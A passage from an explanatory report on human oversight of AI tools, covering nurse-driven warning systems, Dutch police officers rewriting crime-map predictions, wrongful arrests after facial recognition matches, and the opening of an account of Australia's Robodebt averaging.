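Timpani is one of three tools that *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) examines in depth. The others are a patient monitor called Oxevision and the charting software of Epic, a health records company. The report was written for the AI Now Institute, an advocacy and research organisation that is strongly critical of the AI industry. It opens with a fictional nurse, Susan, who had asked not to work a shift but has to work it because she could find nobody able to override the scheduling system. By the end of the night she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI and spent part of the shift correcting AI-written charts.

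Susan is a composite of real nurses' experiences, so her night shows what a shift can be like rather than what is typical. The report's inventory of tools has a firmer basis. Wells and Park collected the tools that nurses named in focus groups, added others from industry and news sources, and refined the list after a workshop. They left out older scores with fixed rules, such as the Braden scale for bedsore risk. That is a reasonable way to define AI, but it means the inventory understates how many scores and alerts a nurse has to handle.

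Hospitals tend to assess AI tools one at a time. Each tool may need only a few minutes of checking, but nurses have to fit the checks for all of them into one shift, often without guidance on who is responsible if a tool is wrong. Mount Sinai Health System in New York, for example, says that Sofiya, an AI agent that phones patients before a heart procedure, saved more than 200 hours of nursing time in five months. Denash Forbes, a nurse there for 37 years, told the city council that nurses still have to check Sofiya's work. If the 200 hours don't account for that checking, the real saving is smaller.

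### Trials of alerts, and a tool that listens to nurses

Accurate alerts do not always help patients. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), 10.4 percent of the patients who set off an alert died, compared with 1.2 percent of the others. Yet flagged patients whose nurses were notified were no less likely to die or need intensive care than flagged patients in the comparison group. A later trial of 571 patients, *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, sent the alerts straight to a rapid response team. About 18 percent of patients went to intensive care whether or not the team saw the alerts.

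Perhaps the staff already knew which patients were sickest, or had nothing more to offer them. Both trials tested older systems, so they are weak evidence of how accurate current models are, but better accuracy alone would not solve either problem.

AI tools for detecting sepsis also have a mixed record. Smith writes in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that they produced "statistically minimal results" for years. Many American hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model, and later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than Epic had suggested in its marketing. Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model, and that a second version performs better still.

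The strongest evidence in favour of alerts comes from a tool that bases them on nurses' own judgment. A nurse worried about a patient checks on them more often and at unusual times, and each check leaves an entry in the record. Rossetti and her colleagues at Columbia University developed the CONCERN Early Warning System, which uses a statistical model to detect these patterns. Every hour it rates each patient's risk as low, medium or high and shows the rating to the whole care team.

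*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* reports that other staff rarely read the concerns nurses write in the record, although a nurse's concern is a valid reason to act before a patient's vital signs change. CONCERN alerts doctors to a nurse's suspicion that they may not have heard. This may be why it is useful where some of the Sepsis Watch calls were not. The doctor who had ordered blood cultures, for example, already suspected what the call reported.

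CONCERN's developers tested it between October 2020 and October 2022 in 74 units of four hospitals. They randomly assigned half the units to use the tool and the other half to continue usual care. The trial covered 60,893 patients and excluded patients in palliative care and patients with do-not-resuscitate orders.

In the units with CONCERN, 0.55 percent of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95 percent in the others, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. The difference is four deaths per 1,000 patients. Rossetti puts the reduction in the risk of death at 35.6 percent. The raw rates give about 42 percent, so her figure presumably adjusts for differences between the two groups of patients.

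Patients in the CONCERN units also went home more than half a day sooner on average, and their risk of sepsis was 7.5 percent lower. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that these patients were about 25 percent more likely to be transferred to intensive care. One would expect both more transfers and fewer deaths if doctors were acting on nurses' worries sooner.

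Rossetti is a named inventor on a patent application for the technology, so a trial by researchers with no stake in it would be valuable. The existing trial compared the tool with usual care, so it doesn't show whether a hospital could get some of the same benefit more cheaply, for example by giving every nurse the right to summon a doctor when worried about a patient. The tool also misses many patients who deteriorate. Rossetti reports that it found 64 percent of cases on ordinary acute wards and 59 percent in intensive care. When it predicted deterioration, it was right 81 percent of the time on the wards and 43 percent of the time in intensive care. She also states that its predictions are more than 97 percent accurate overall, but that figure is less informative because, when few patients deteriorate, a tool that rated everyone as safe would be right most of the time too.

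CONCERN also depends on nurses having time to act on their worries. On a badly understaffed ward, a nurse who is worried about a patient may still manage only the scheduled checks, and the record will then look as if nobody is worried. Automatic charting software could also weaken the signal if entries no longer showed when a nurse had chosen to check on a patient. In either case, the tool could give a deteriorating patient a low rating, and a doctor who trusted the rating would have less reason to visit.

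## Dutch police officers who translate crime predictions

Police managers in a large Dutch city, like the doctors whom Duke's nurses phoned, received a model's predictions through go-betweens. The doctors knew that a model had raised the alarm and could argue with the nurse about it. But the police managers could not tell which parts of the advice they received came from the model, and eventually hardly any of it did.

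The Dutch police used the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) from 2015 to 2025 to predict where and when crimes were likely. Police data scientists built it in-house, inspired by the American tool PredPol, so that the force would not have to share sensitive data with an outside company. Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva studied how one station used CAS in their ethnography *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*. Waardenburg (2021) gives a full account in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*. Over 31 months of fieldwork, from October 2016 to April 2019, she spent 565 hours observing the station's intelligence department and conducted 33 formal interviews.

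### What the maps showed

CAS divided the country into squares measuring 125 by 125 metres. Every week it estimated how likely common crimes such as burglary and car theft were in each square, and it showed the riskier squares in darker colours on a map. Users could view the map for a particular crime and four-hour block of the coming week. By 2019 the system was running nationwide. According to the article *Predictive policing*, this made the Netherlands the first country to use such a tool on a national scale.

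To train the model, the data scientists described each square at two-week intervals over three years, using 47 facts. Of these, 28 concerned past crime, such as the time since the last burglary, and 19 concerned the population, such as the average house price. The data scientists also recorded whether the crime had happened in each two-week period. They then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each fact a weight and adds up the results:

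*s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇*

*probability of a crime = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))*

Each x is a fact about the square, and each b is a weight that the model learned from past crimes. The higher the sum s, the higher the probability.

Police managers never really looked at the maps. One told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." Evaluators from the Dutch police academy, who had followed a trial of the system in 2015, suggested that intelligence officers turn the maps into something managers could use. The intelligence officers were back-office staff who had mostly searched databases for their colleagues. They came to influence what the police on the street did, though they were not frontline workers in the strict sense because they did not deal with the public.

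The evaluators wanted the officers to update the predictions, for instance after a burglar's arrest, add useful information and explain why a crime was likely. The data scientists thought the officers could do this without knowing how the model worked.

### Five ways to translate a prediction

Waardenburg identifies five translation practices. At first the officers only extracted and transferred predictions, which made them messengers. To extract the predictions, an officer clicked through 168 combinations of time block and crime type and typed the results into a document. A typical entry was "burglary, Monday, between 12:00 and 16:00", followed by a neighbourhood. Doing this thoroughly took a day or two.

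Transferring meant passing on the list of predictions unchanged. One officer, Eva (all names are pseudonyms), told a management meeting that she had struggled to interpret the predictions, so she had taken CAS "at face value" and brought the full list. Managers found such lists too long and too vague to use.

The officers then became interpreters, examining predictions to find the reasons behind them. They wondered, for example, why CAS so often predicted burglaries in the morning. A resident who is out from eight until six can't say when the burglar came, so the police report gives the whole period. The officers concluded that CAS treated these burglaries as if they had happened at eight. If they were right, the map led police to patrol in the morning because of burglaries that could have happened at any time during the day.

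They suggested a different calculation, but the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". When another officer reported that CAS was predicting car break-ins in a place where cars were not allowed, the lead developer insisted it was a parking area. The Dutch officers apparently identified a fault but could not get anyone to fix it, whereas Allegheny's hotline staff seem to have worked around one without identifying it.

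The officers also asked to see which facts each prediction was based on. One officer, Fred, explained that if a square was dark because of past crimes, police could patrol there, but if it was dark because the residents were wealthy, police should warn them to improve their locks. The data scientists gave the officers a list of all the variables and said that the model's reasoning was probably too complex for people to follow.

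Waardenburg calls this gap in understanding impassable, which seems too strong for a logistic regression. Because s is a sum, a program could have shown how much of it came from the 28 facts about crime and how much from the 19 about population, which is roughly the distinction Fred wanted. This split would have been better than guessing, although it would not have revealed causes and becomes unreliable when the two sets of facts rise and fall together.

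Interpreters also domesticated predictions, or adapted them to police work. They asked patrol officers about the locks, parking and street lighting in a predicted area. They cut the weekly list from an average of 28 time blocks and 56 locations to five time blocks and two locations, and added notes such as "mainly student houses" or the name of a possible suspect. They also deleted burglary predictions if there had been no burglaries the week before. This may have removed the most useful predictions, since the police already knew where last week's burglaries were.

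Finally, the officers became curators, who substituted their own advice for the predictions. They had the local IT desk build an Excel-based tool that sorted past police reports and took account of the whole period in which a burglary could have happened. It made no predictions, but the officers could see how it reached its results. They used it to pick out problems and sometimes checked afterwards whether CAS agreed. An officer called Wendy said, "We don't refer to CAS anymore." When intelligence officers from other stations met towards the end of the fieldwork, they also stressed the need to replace predictions, so the practice was probably not confined to one department.

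### From the back office to the management meeting

The shorter advice made the intelligence officers more influential. Managers gave them about 20 minutes at the start of regular management meetings and usually sent police where they suggested. In one email, managers announced that a specialised team would spend two weeks in a particular area because of the burglary predictions.

*Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, describes how intelligence officers came to influence individual shifts. The police commander began meeting an intelligence officer every morning to hear which crimes, places and times to stress at the briefing. Managers took over writing the to-do lists for police on the street, which neighbourhood officers had previously done, and relied mainly on the intelligence officers for this task.

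During this period the station won a national award because burglaries had fallen by 47 percent in a year. Managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. Waardenburg points out other possible reasons for the fall, such as criminals moving from burglary to cybercrime. If better-directed patrols did help, some of the credit would belong to the officers, who kept only about two of every 56 locations on the list.

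### Human judgement that passed for the algorithm's

Officers could not have followed every prediction, because no station can watch 56 places a week on top of its other work. A fairer comparison would be between the two locations they chose and the two that CAS rated most likely. The ethnography did not make this comparison, and it would be hard to make afterwards, because if police visit a street and no burglary follows, either the prediction was wrong or the patrol deterred the burglar. So it is unclear whether the officers chose better than CAS would have. They had information that the model lacked, but so did the mid-Atlantic bail judges, most of whom did worse than their tool.

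Some of the officers' choices had little to do with accuracy. In November 2017, an officer called Louisa was deciding where to send burglary patrols. CAS had highlighted two places that often appeared on the map and two that had never appeared before. She and a colleague chose the new ones because they thought police would get bored with the usual places and take new ones more seriously. They may have been right, but the police who went there had no way of knowing that this was the reason.

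A briefing in June 2018 shows how hard such choices were to challenge. After CAS predicted a high level of nuisance, Louisa had searched the police databases for a suspect who might be connected with it and put him on the slide. A couple of police officers objected that he was a much tougher criminal and that watching him for mere nuisance was ridiculous. The commander replied that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would "surely be a reasonable link", and nobody questioned it further.

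The data scientists had kept data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling. But Louisa named an individual on her slide, next to a prediction that seemed to support her choice. She may have had good grounds, but the slide did not separate her judgement from the model's output.

Police who did not understand the algorithm tended to defer to it. One said that with so many variables, "that machine must really be a monster!" Another, Harry, thought that neighbourhood officers were subjective and had their own agendas, and he preferred recommendations based on data. But those recommendations also depended heavily on the judgement of a colleague.

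When a worker overrides a tool openly, other people can compare the output with the decision. Allegheny County, for example, could count how often staff rejected a mandatory flag and look into those cases. The Dutch managers saw only a recommendation. Suppose an intelligence officer uses a slide to recommend patrolling one street on a Friday evening, and burglars strike on the other side of town. CAS may have missed the burglary, the officer may have deleted a correct prediction, or the officer may never have opened the map. A manager who sees only the slide can't tell whether to ask for a better model or question the officer's judgement.

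This left neither the tool nor the officers accountable. The data scientists believed that the intelligence officers were helping managers to use CAS, so CAS could get credit for a good result even if the advice had come from a spreadsheet. The officers seldom had to defend their reasoning, because their colleagues assumed it was based on data and a complex algorithm.

The managers contributed to this by asking for as little detail as possible and looking at their phones while the officers explained their advice. But some of the concealment was deliberate. The head of intelligence told his staff, "We should keep these choices away from police management," because managers only needed a clear recommendation.

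The officers' check on the AI was partly formal and partly informal. Their job description included interpreting predictions, but nobody had asked them to stop using the predictions. Their involvement may have protected the public from a poor tool, but it also prevented managers from finding out that the tool was poor.

### Staff who ignored advice about online fraud

Another group of Dutch police staff made less use of an algorithm's advice from the start. Soares, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2024) spent 45 hours observing these staff, who assess reports of online fraud, and conducted 12 in-depth interviews. In an early outline of the research, *Algorithmization at the Dutch National Police*, Soares (2021) wrote that the department processed these reports with a tool called Intelligent Crime Reporting.

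The staff found the software useful for administration because it organised the data and left them more time for assessments that needed careful judgement. But they ignored its advice on decisions and relied mainly on their own professional judgement. Since they received the advice and assessed the reports themselves, someone later in the process was less likely than at Waardenburg's station to mistake their judgement for the algorithm's.

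If staff always ignore advice, it has no effect on their decisions, whether it is right or wrong. Soares and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how to make an algorithm's advice persuasive to staff as well as accurate. More persuasive advice would help if it is usually better than the staff's own judgement, but staff would also be more likely to follow it when it is wrong.

In a 2023 study from the same research project, ALGOPOL, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that frontline workers trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. The intelligence officers who had already identified a problem before checking it against CAS's predictions were using the tool in a similar way. Workers who follow a tool only when its recommendations match their own judgement will make the same decisions as before, but with more confidence.

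### The end of the system

The police kept changing CAS after the fieldwork ended, and after 2022 they stopped using neighbourhood statistics such as income. According to the *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model's final inputs were recent crimes in and around each square and the number of known suspects living nearby. The entry's "human intervention" section lists, as a safeguard, the staff who turned the results into advice.

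In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that the police were not doing enough to check the model for bias, according to a minister's answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2022). The police began phasing out CAS on 1 December 2025, and the newspaper NRC reported in February 2026 that they had dropped it quietly.

In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel 'Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme'*, the justice minister, van Weel (2026), told parliament that CAS had helped several police teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. He said it no longer met the force's standards and that fixing it would have taken more effort than it was worth. He also said that CAS had only indicated the likelihood of crime in an area, never for a person, and that police always needed human judgement and a concrete reason before acting. That describes the map correctly, but the slide police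 saw at the June 2018 briefing included a suspect.

Preventive work is hard to evaluate, as van Weel pointed out. Judging the value of CAS would have been even harder at the station Waardenburg studied, because managers did not know that the advice they were acting on drew little on the system.

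## Detectives, facial recognition matches and wrongful arrests

Unlike the Dutch crime maps, which pointed police towards places, a facial recognition search points a detective towards a particular person. Accepting a wrong result can therefore put an innocent person in jail. In the American cases that have become public, someone usually found the error only after the arrest.

### How a search produces a suspect

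Police start with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that often comes from a security camera. The software converts the face into a template, which is a string of numbers describing its features. It compares this template with those of the images in a database, gives each pair a similarity score, and returns a list of candidates with the highest scores first. The top candidate is simply

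*the person i in the database for whom similarity(probe, image i) is largest*

Someone in a facial recognition database is always the closest match to the photo police submit, whether or not the person they want is in the database. Some systems leave out candidates below a minimum score, but in a large database the wrong person may well score above it.

The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, runs a facial recognition database called FACES for police across the state. It held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. The ACLU helped bring the lawsuit for Robert Dillon, whom Florida police arrested after a false match.

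Officers often quote the similarity score as a percentage, which is easy to mistake for the chance that the match is right. Suppose that one stranger in ten million would score 93 percent or more against a certain probe image (the rate is invented for illustration). A search of 38.5 million images would then return about four such strangers. Even if the right man was also in the database and scored just as high, a detective who picked one of the five at random would be wrong four times out of five.

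Poor images make errors more likely. A driving licence photograph shows a well-lit face looking straight at the camera, while a still from a restaurant's security footage may show a face half in shadow and turned to one side.

### A match is only a lead

Police policies commonly treat a match as a lead to investigate, not an identification. The Jacksonville Beach Police Department in Florida has had such a rule since April 2022. Its order describes results from FACES as "strictly investigative leads" and requires officers to base any action on the agency's own identification.

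This rule is sensible because a facial recognition match doesn't show where anyone was on the night of a crime. But it leaves the detective's investigation as the main safeguard, and the ACLU points out that the Jacksonville Beach order did not set out what that investigation must include. The order had no standard for the probe image, no list of evidence to obtain before seeking a warrant, and no requirement for a supervisor to review the result. The checking was formal oversight because the department had assigned it, but each detective could decide how much to do.

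A detective can compare the two photographs by eye, but this obvious check is weak because the software chose the candidate for the faces' similarity. Even professional facial examiners made errors about 30 percent of the time on average on simulated tasks, according to the ACLU.

A photo line-up has the same weakness. Police ask a witness to pick out the culprit from a set containing the candidate's photograph and "fillers", which are pictures of people who resemble the candidate but whom police know to be innocent. Because the software chose the candidate for resembling the culprit, he probably looks more like the culprit than the fillers do, even if he is innocent.

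The effect on the evidence can be large. The standard way to update a suspicion is

*odds of guilt after the pick = odds before × (chance of the pick if guilty ÷ chance of the pick if innocent)*

In an invented example, a detective starts with a 20 percent chance that the candidate is guilty, or odds of 1 to 4. If witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time and an ordinary innocent one 5 percent of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by 12 and raises the chance of guilt to 75 percent. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 40 percent of the time, a pick raises the chance of guilt to only 27 percent. A detective who treats the line-up as independent confirmation will therefore be far too confident.

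The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false facial recognition matches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo line-up. Detroit and Indiana now forbid police to arrest someone based only on a match and a line-up.

### The Jacksonville arrests

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Dillon, a commercial crabber, lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers and says he had never been to the town. The account below comes from the complaint his lawyers filed in July 2026, so its claims about what police did and failed to do are allegations.

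An officer photographed the restaurant's security footage off a computer screen with his phone. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, apparently sent those photographs to neighbouring agencies. James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, had them run through facial recognition and reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". The ACLU believes that Walters did not warn O'Connell that the match was only a lead or tell him how many other candidates the search had returned, and there is no sign that O'Connell asked.

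O'Connell phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon denied everything, offered to cooperate and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. He recalls O'Connell replying, "I'm convinced it's you." Dillon then called his local police, where an employee thought the call was a hoax, and the Jacksonville Beach police, where someone said it sounded like a scam. He heard nothing more until a deputy came to arrest him eight months later.

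The complaint lists several facts that O'Connell had or could have obtained before he applied for the warrant:

| Evidence | Why it mattered | What allegedly happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| The restaurant manager called the suspect a regular customer | Dillon lived over 300 miles away | O'Connell left both facts out of the application |
| Number plate cameras | They had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county from 1 to 3 November | O'Connell requested the search but left out the result |
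| Dillon's denial and his scar | The scar could be compared with the footage | O'Connell did not record the call |
| Mobile ordering and payment records | The suspect seemed to have ordered online, so they might have named him | Police never requested them |
| Footage of the suspect's earlier visits | It might have shown his face more clearly | Police never reviewed it |

Some of this evidence is weak on its own. The camera search covered only three days, these cameras miss cars, and a guilty man would probably deny the crime too. But someone is unlikely to be a regular at a fast-food restaurant 300 miles from home, and O'Connell could have noticed this contradiction on the day he received the match.

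He did have what looked like confirmation, because the manager picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was "100%" sure. The ACLU stresses that she had been busy that night and had not witnessed the whole incident. But she had seen the suspect several times before, which should have made her better than most witnesses at recognising him, and she still chose the wrong man.

The case file has no entries from 19 January to 31 July 2024, when O'Connell applied for the warrant. A judge signed it the next day. Dillon spent a night in jail and had to pledge the title to his truck to post bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that he was later cleared.

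The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office also arrested Jalil Richardson in a separate case. According to Atlanta Black Star, someone with a fake Georgia identity card had sold a stolen car for $30,000 in a supermarket car park in April 2025. Richardson's wife told Action News Jax that officers had described her husband as an "85% match" (*Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his*). The buyer then picked Richardson from a photo line-up. He made the same mistake as the restaurant manager, even though he had dealt with the culprit face to face and the manager had not.

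Richardson's timecards showed that he had been at work in North Carolina, nearly 400 miles away. Police could have asked his employer before the arrest, but Richardson said they had not tried to contact him. He learned of the warrant when he called the police to his home in Charlotte about something else. He spent 33 days in jail there and another 50 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026. By then he had lost his job and his family had lost their home.

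The sheriff's office responded that its investigators have many tools besides facial recognition, and it objected to blaming the arrest on AI. That response is fair in that the investigators used a line-up as well as a facial recognition search, but it does not explain why they missed the timecards.

Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes another Jacksonville arrest, that of a 38-year-old man she calls "Nick". The arrest cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes the city's wrongful arrests to police treating candidate matches as probable cause (the reasonable grounds American police need to make an arrest) when they should have investigated further.

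### A Tennessee woman and a North Dakota warrant

In July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota. She spent six months in jail, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026). Her lawsuit alleges that the North Dakota police used a facial recognition result as probable cause without corroborating evidence. The Constitution requires probable cause for an arrest warrant, whatever Fargo's own policy on facial recognition required.

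Bank records reportedly cleared her, ending the case. Detectives can seek such records before an arrest, so an earlier check could probably have prevented hers.

Lipps, Richardson and Dillon all lived hundreds of miles from the crime. So did some of the others on the ACLU's list, such as Randal Quran Reid, whom Georgia police arrested on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Searching a bigger database brings in more lookalikes who live far away. Distance does not clear a suspect, because culprits travel, but it should prompt a detective to ask what besides the face connects the suspect to the place.

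That question is harder to ask later. The officers who went to Lipps's home had a warrant to carry out, and it was not their job to judge the strength of the match behind it. As with the slides at the Dutch police station, people later in the process saw a conclusion without the output it came from.

### The Osorio ruling

Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit has produced the clearest judicial statement so far about arrests based on facial recognition matches. Police arrested him in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, after Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, identified him with facial recognition. According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police allowed officers to use a match as a lead but not as proof of identity. He alleges that Kilmer relied on the match alone. In 2025, Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque, and prosecutors dropped the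 charges. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that a person has committed a crime (quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026, which draws on a Reuters report).

A judge's signature on a warrant normally gives an officer some protection, because the judge has independently reviewed the evidence. But that review depends on what the officer discloses. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

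Kilmer had also claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. He argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation, but Meredith declined to grant him immunity at this stage. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling is not a finding that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. Kilmer can still contest the facts, and can raise immunity again once there is evidence about them. Other courts do not have to follow the decision.

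The phrase "conclusion by AI" also slightly overstates the software's role. A search only ranks faces by likeness. If Osorio is right, Kilmer himself drew the conclusion about who committed the crime.

A Detroit case suggests that much may depend on the word "uncorroborated". Police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 after a facial recognition match and after a witness picked her from a photo line-up. She was eight months pregnant and was held for ten hours. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that Judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the suit against the officer who had prepared the warrant, because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause.

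If the reasoning in Osorio's case depended on whether police used a line-up, it may not help people in the most common situation, where a witness seems to confirm the match. Police could comply by adding a line-up that mostly repeats the software's error.

Courts that look mainly at what officers knew may do little to make them find out more. Levy noted that the Detroit officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would have cleared Woodruff. Part of the case against O'Connell, by contrast, is that he checked the number plates and left the result out of his application. He could not have been accused of that omission if he had never checked.

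### Are detectives a "moral crumple zone"?

Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who studied Sepsis Watch, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In Elish's account, the person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice.

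Detectives also have little control over the technology. If the complaint is right, O'Connell received one name and one percentage from another agency and could not tell how the software had produced them. His department had not told him how to verify a match, and no supervisor reviewed this one.

But O'Connell could control the arrest without controlling the software. He had more than seven months between receiving the match and applying for the warrant, whereas the Air France pilots had less than five minutes. He may have had a heavy caseload in those months, and detectives ration their time as other frontline workers do, but including the customer's 300-mile journey in the warrant application would have taken hardly any time. Dillon blames the police as well as the technology. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* quotes him as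 saying that the police relied on the technology "instead of doing their jobs and actually investigating".

It is unclear whether detectives usually take the blame. The Jacksonville Beach police promoted O'Connell to corporal four months after Dillon's arrest, and the officer in Detroit won her case. Osorio is suing the detective, but Dillon is also suing the sergeant who passed on the match, the sheriff and the city.

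Dillon's lawyers describe O'Connell as an officer with a record of poor judgment, but they also call his conduct the predictable result of the department's failure to train and supervise its staff. These claims can both be true, because when a department leaves the checking to each detective's judgment, a suspect's protection depends on which detective gets the case.

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits the lead-only rule better than it fits these detectives, though it would fit a detective with no training and no time to investigate. Under the rule, every arrest on a false match counts as a failure to investigate, however poor the image or misleading the score. According to the ACLU, the FACES training materials make the user responsible for deciding whether two faces match, but set no numerical standard for image quality and no procedure for deciding. An agency can then blame the officer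 for each wrongful arrest and keep running searches as before.

### The false matches that officers discard

These cases cannot show how often detectives check a match properly, though they might give the impression that it is rare. Suppose a detective receives a false match, phones the candidate's employer, learns that he was at work during the crime and drops the lead. There is no arrest or lawsuit, and the candidate may never know that police considered him.

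Incident databases leave out such successes by design. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a database of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry on Dillon, *Florida Man Wrongfully Arrested After Faulty AI Facial Recognition Match* (2026), classifies the case as an incident because the false match led to an arrest that harmed him. If O'Connell had compared the scar with the footage and closed the file, the database would have had no such harm to list.

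The missing cases matter because the success rate of checking is

*share of false matches caught = false matches discarded ÷ (false matches discarded + false matches acted on)*

The 15 wrongful arrests the ACLU lists are false matches that detectives failed to catch. If detectives discarded another 15 false matches, they caught half of them, and if they discarded 1,485, they caught 99 percent. The list of wrongful arrests would be the same in both cases. Comparing detectives with a policy of arresting the top candidate after every search has the same problem. That policy would be disastrous, but nobody can say how many wrongful arrests detectives have prevented without knowing how many false matches they received.

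The ACLU also argues that the investigations behind the known wrongful arrests all followed much the same pattern, in which police trusted the match, obtained a visual identification that seemed to confirm it, and made an arrest without meaningful corroboration. These cases are good evidence of how checking fails, but not of how detectives usually work, since they include only investigations that went wrong.

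The count of failures is incomplete. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. Yu and Wessler, writing for the ACLU, counted her as the fourteenth person wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match. Because of such delays, the total for any recent year will probably grow. Some errors may never come to light. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 sale of crack cocaine, maintains that FACES produced a false match, but he could not get enough information before his trial to challenge it. When Action News Jax asked the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office whether prosecutors had dismissed other cases because of inaccurate matches, the office said it was working on an answer.

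Search logs could help fill the gap. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet requires agencies to keep records of all facial recognition examinations and to update them as the work happens. An auditor could use these records to take a random sample of searches, including those that led to no arrest, and trace what the detective did with each candidate.

The log would also have to record why a detective dropped a lead. Otherwise, a detective who confirmed an alibi and one who never got round to the case would both appear to have rejected the match. Detectives will also have dropped some correct matches, and the comparison should include those mistakes. But when a crime goes unsolved, the auditor cannot tell whether the candidate was guilty. Studies of bail have much the same problem with missing outcomes.

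An agency could avoid that problem by testing detectives on a mock case to which it already knows the answer. The case could involve a volunteer whose photograph is not in the database, so that every candidate the search returns is wrong. The agency could then record how many detectives reject all the candidates, and on what evidence.

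## Welfare debts issued after staff checks were removed

A detective who receives a false match can still drop it before making an arrest. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's unemployment insurance system removed that chance by letting software issue debts and fraud findings that no member of staff had checked. For many people, the agencies therefore put into practice the full obedience that is hypothetical in the obedience comparison.

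Both systems were rule-based automation, in which a computer applies fixed rules written by people, and neither used machine learning. The inquiry into Robodebt called its rules "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The two systems are still relevant to AI because a wrong output does the same damage whether a rule or a trained model produced it. A fixed rule's errors may even be easier to deal with, because the rule makes the same mistake in every similar case and one court ruling can cover them all. A trained model's mistakes may be scattered across cases that have little in common.

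### How averaging created false debts

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran the Centrelink benefits service, used a programme popularly known as Robodebt to look for overpaid benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated what went wrong. Unless another source is named, the figures below come from the inquiry's overview in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

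Australian law bases these benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. The tax office had only the total that an employer reported for a longer period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt compared that total with the earnings the person had declared and asked the person to explain any difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply agreed with the employer's total, the software spread the money evenly:

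*averaged income = income the employer reported ÷ fortnights in the reported period*

It then recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned that amount every fortnight. In a simplified example with invented rules, a student benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A student with no earnings claims it from July to December, finishes her course, and starts a full-time job in January. Her employer reports $26,000 for the financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June.

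| Per fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $0 | $2,000 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | $0 |
| What averaging says she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | $75 | She was not claiming |

She received what she was entitled to. On the averaged figures, however, the department overpaid her by $425 in each of 13 fortnights, so she owes $5,525. Robodebt added a 10 percent penalty, bringing the bill to about $6,078.

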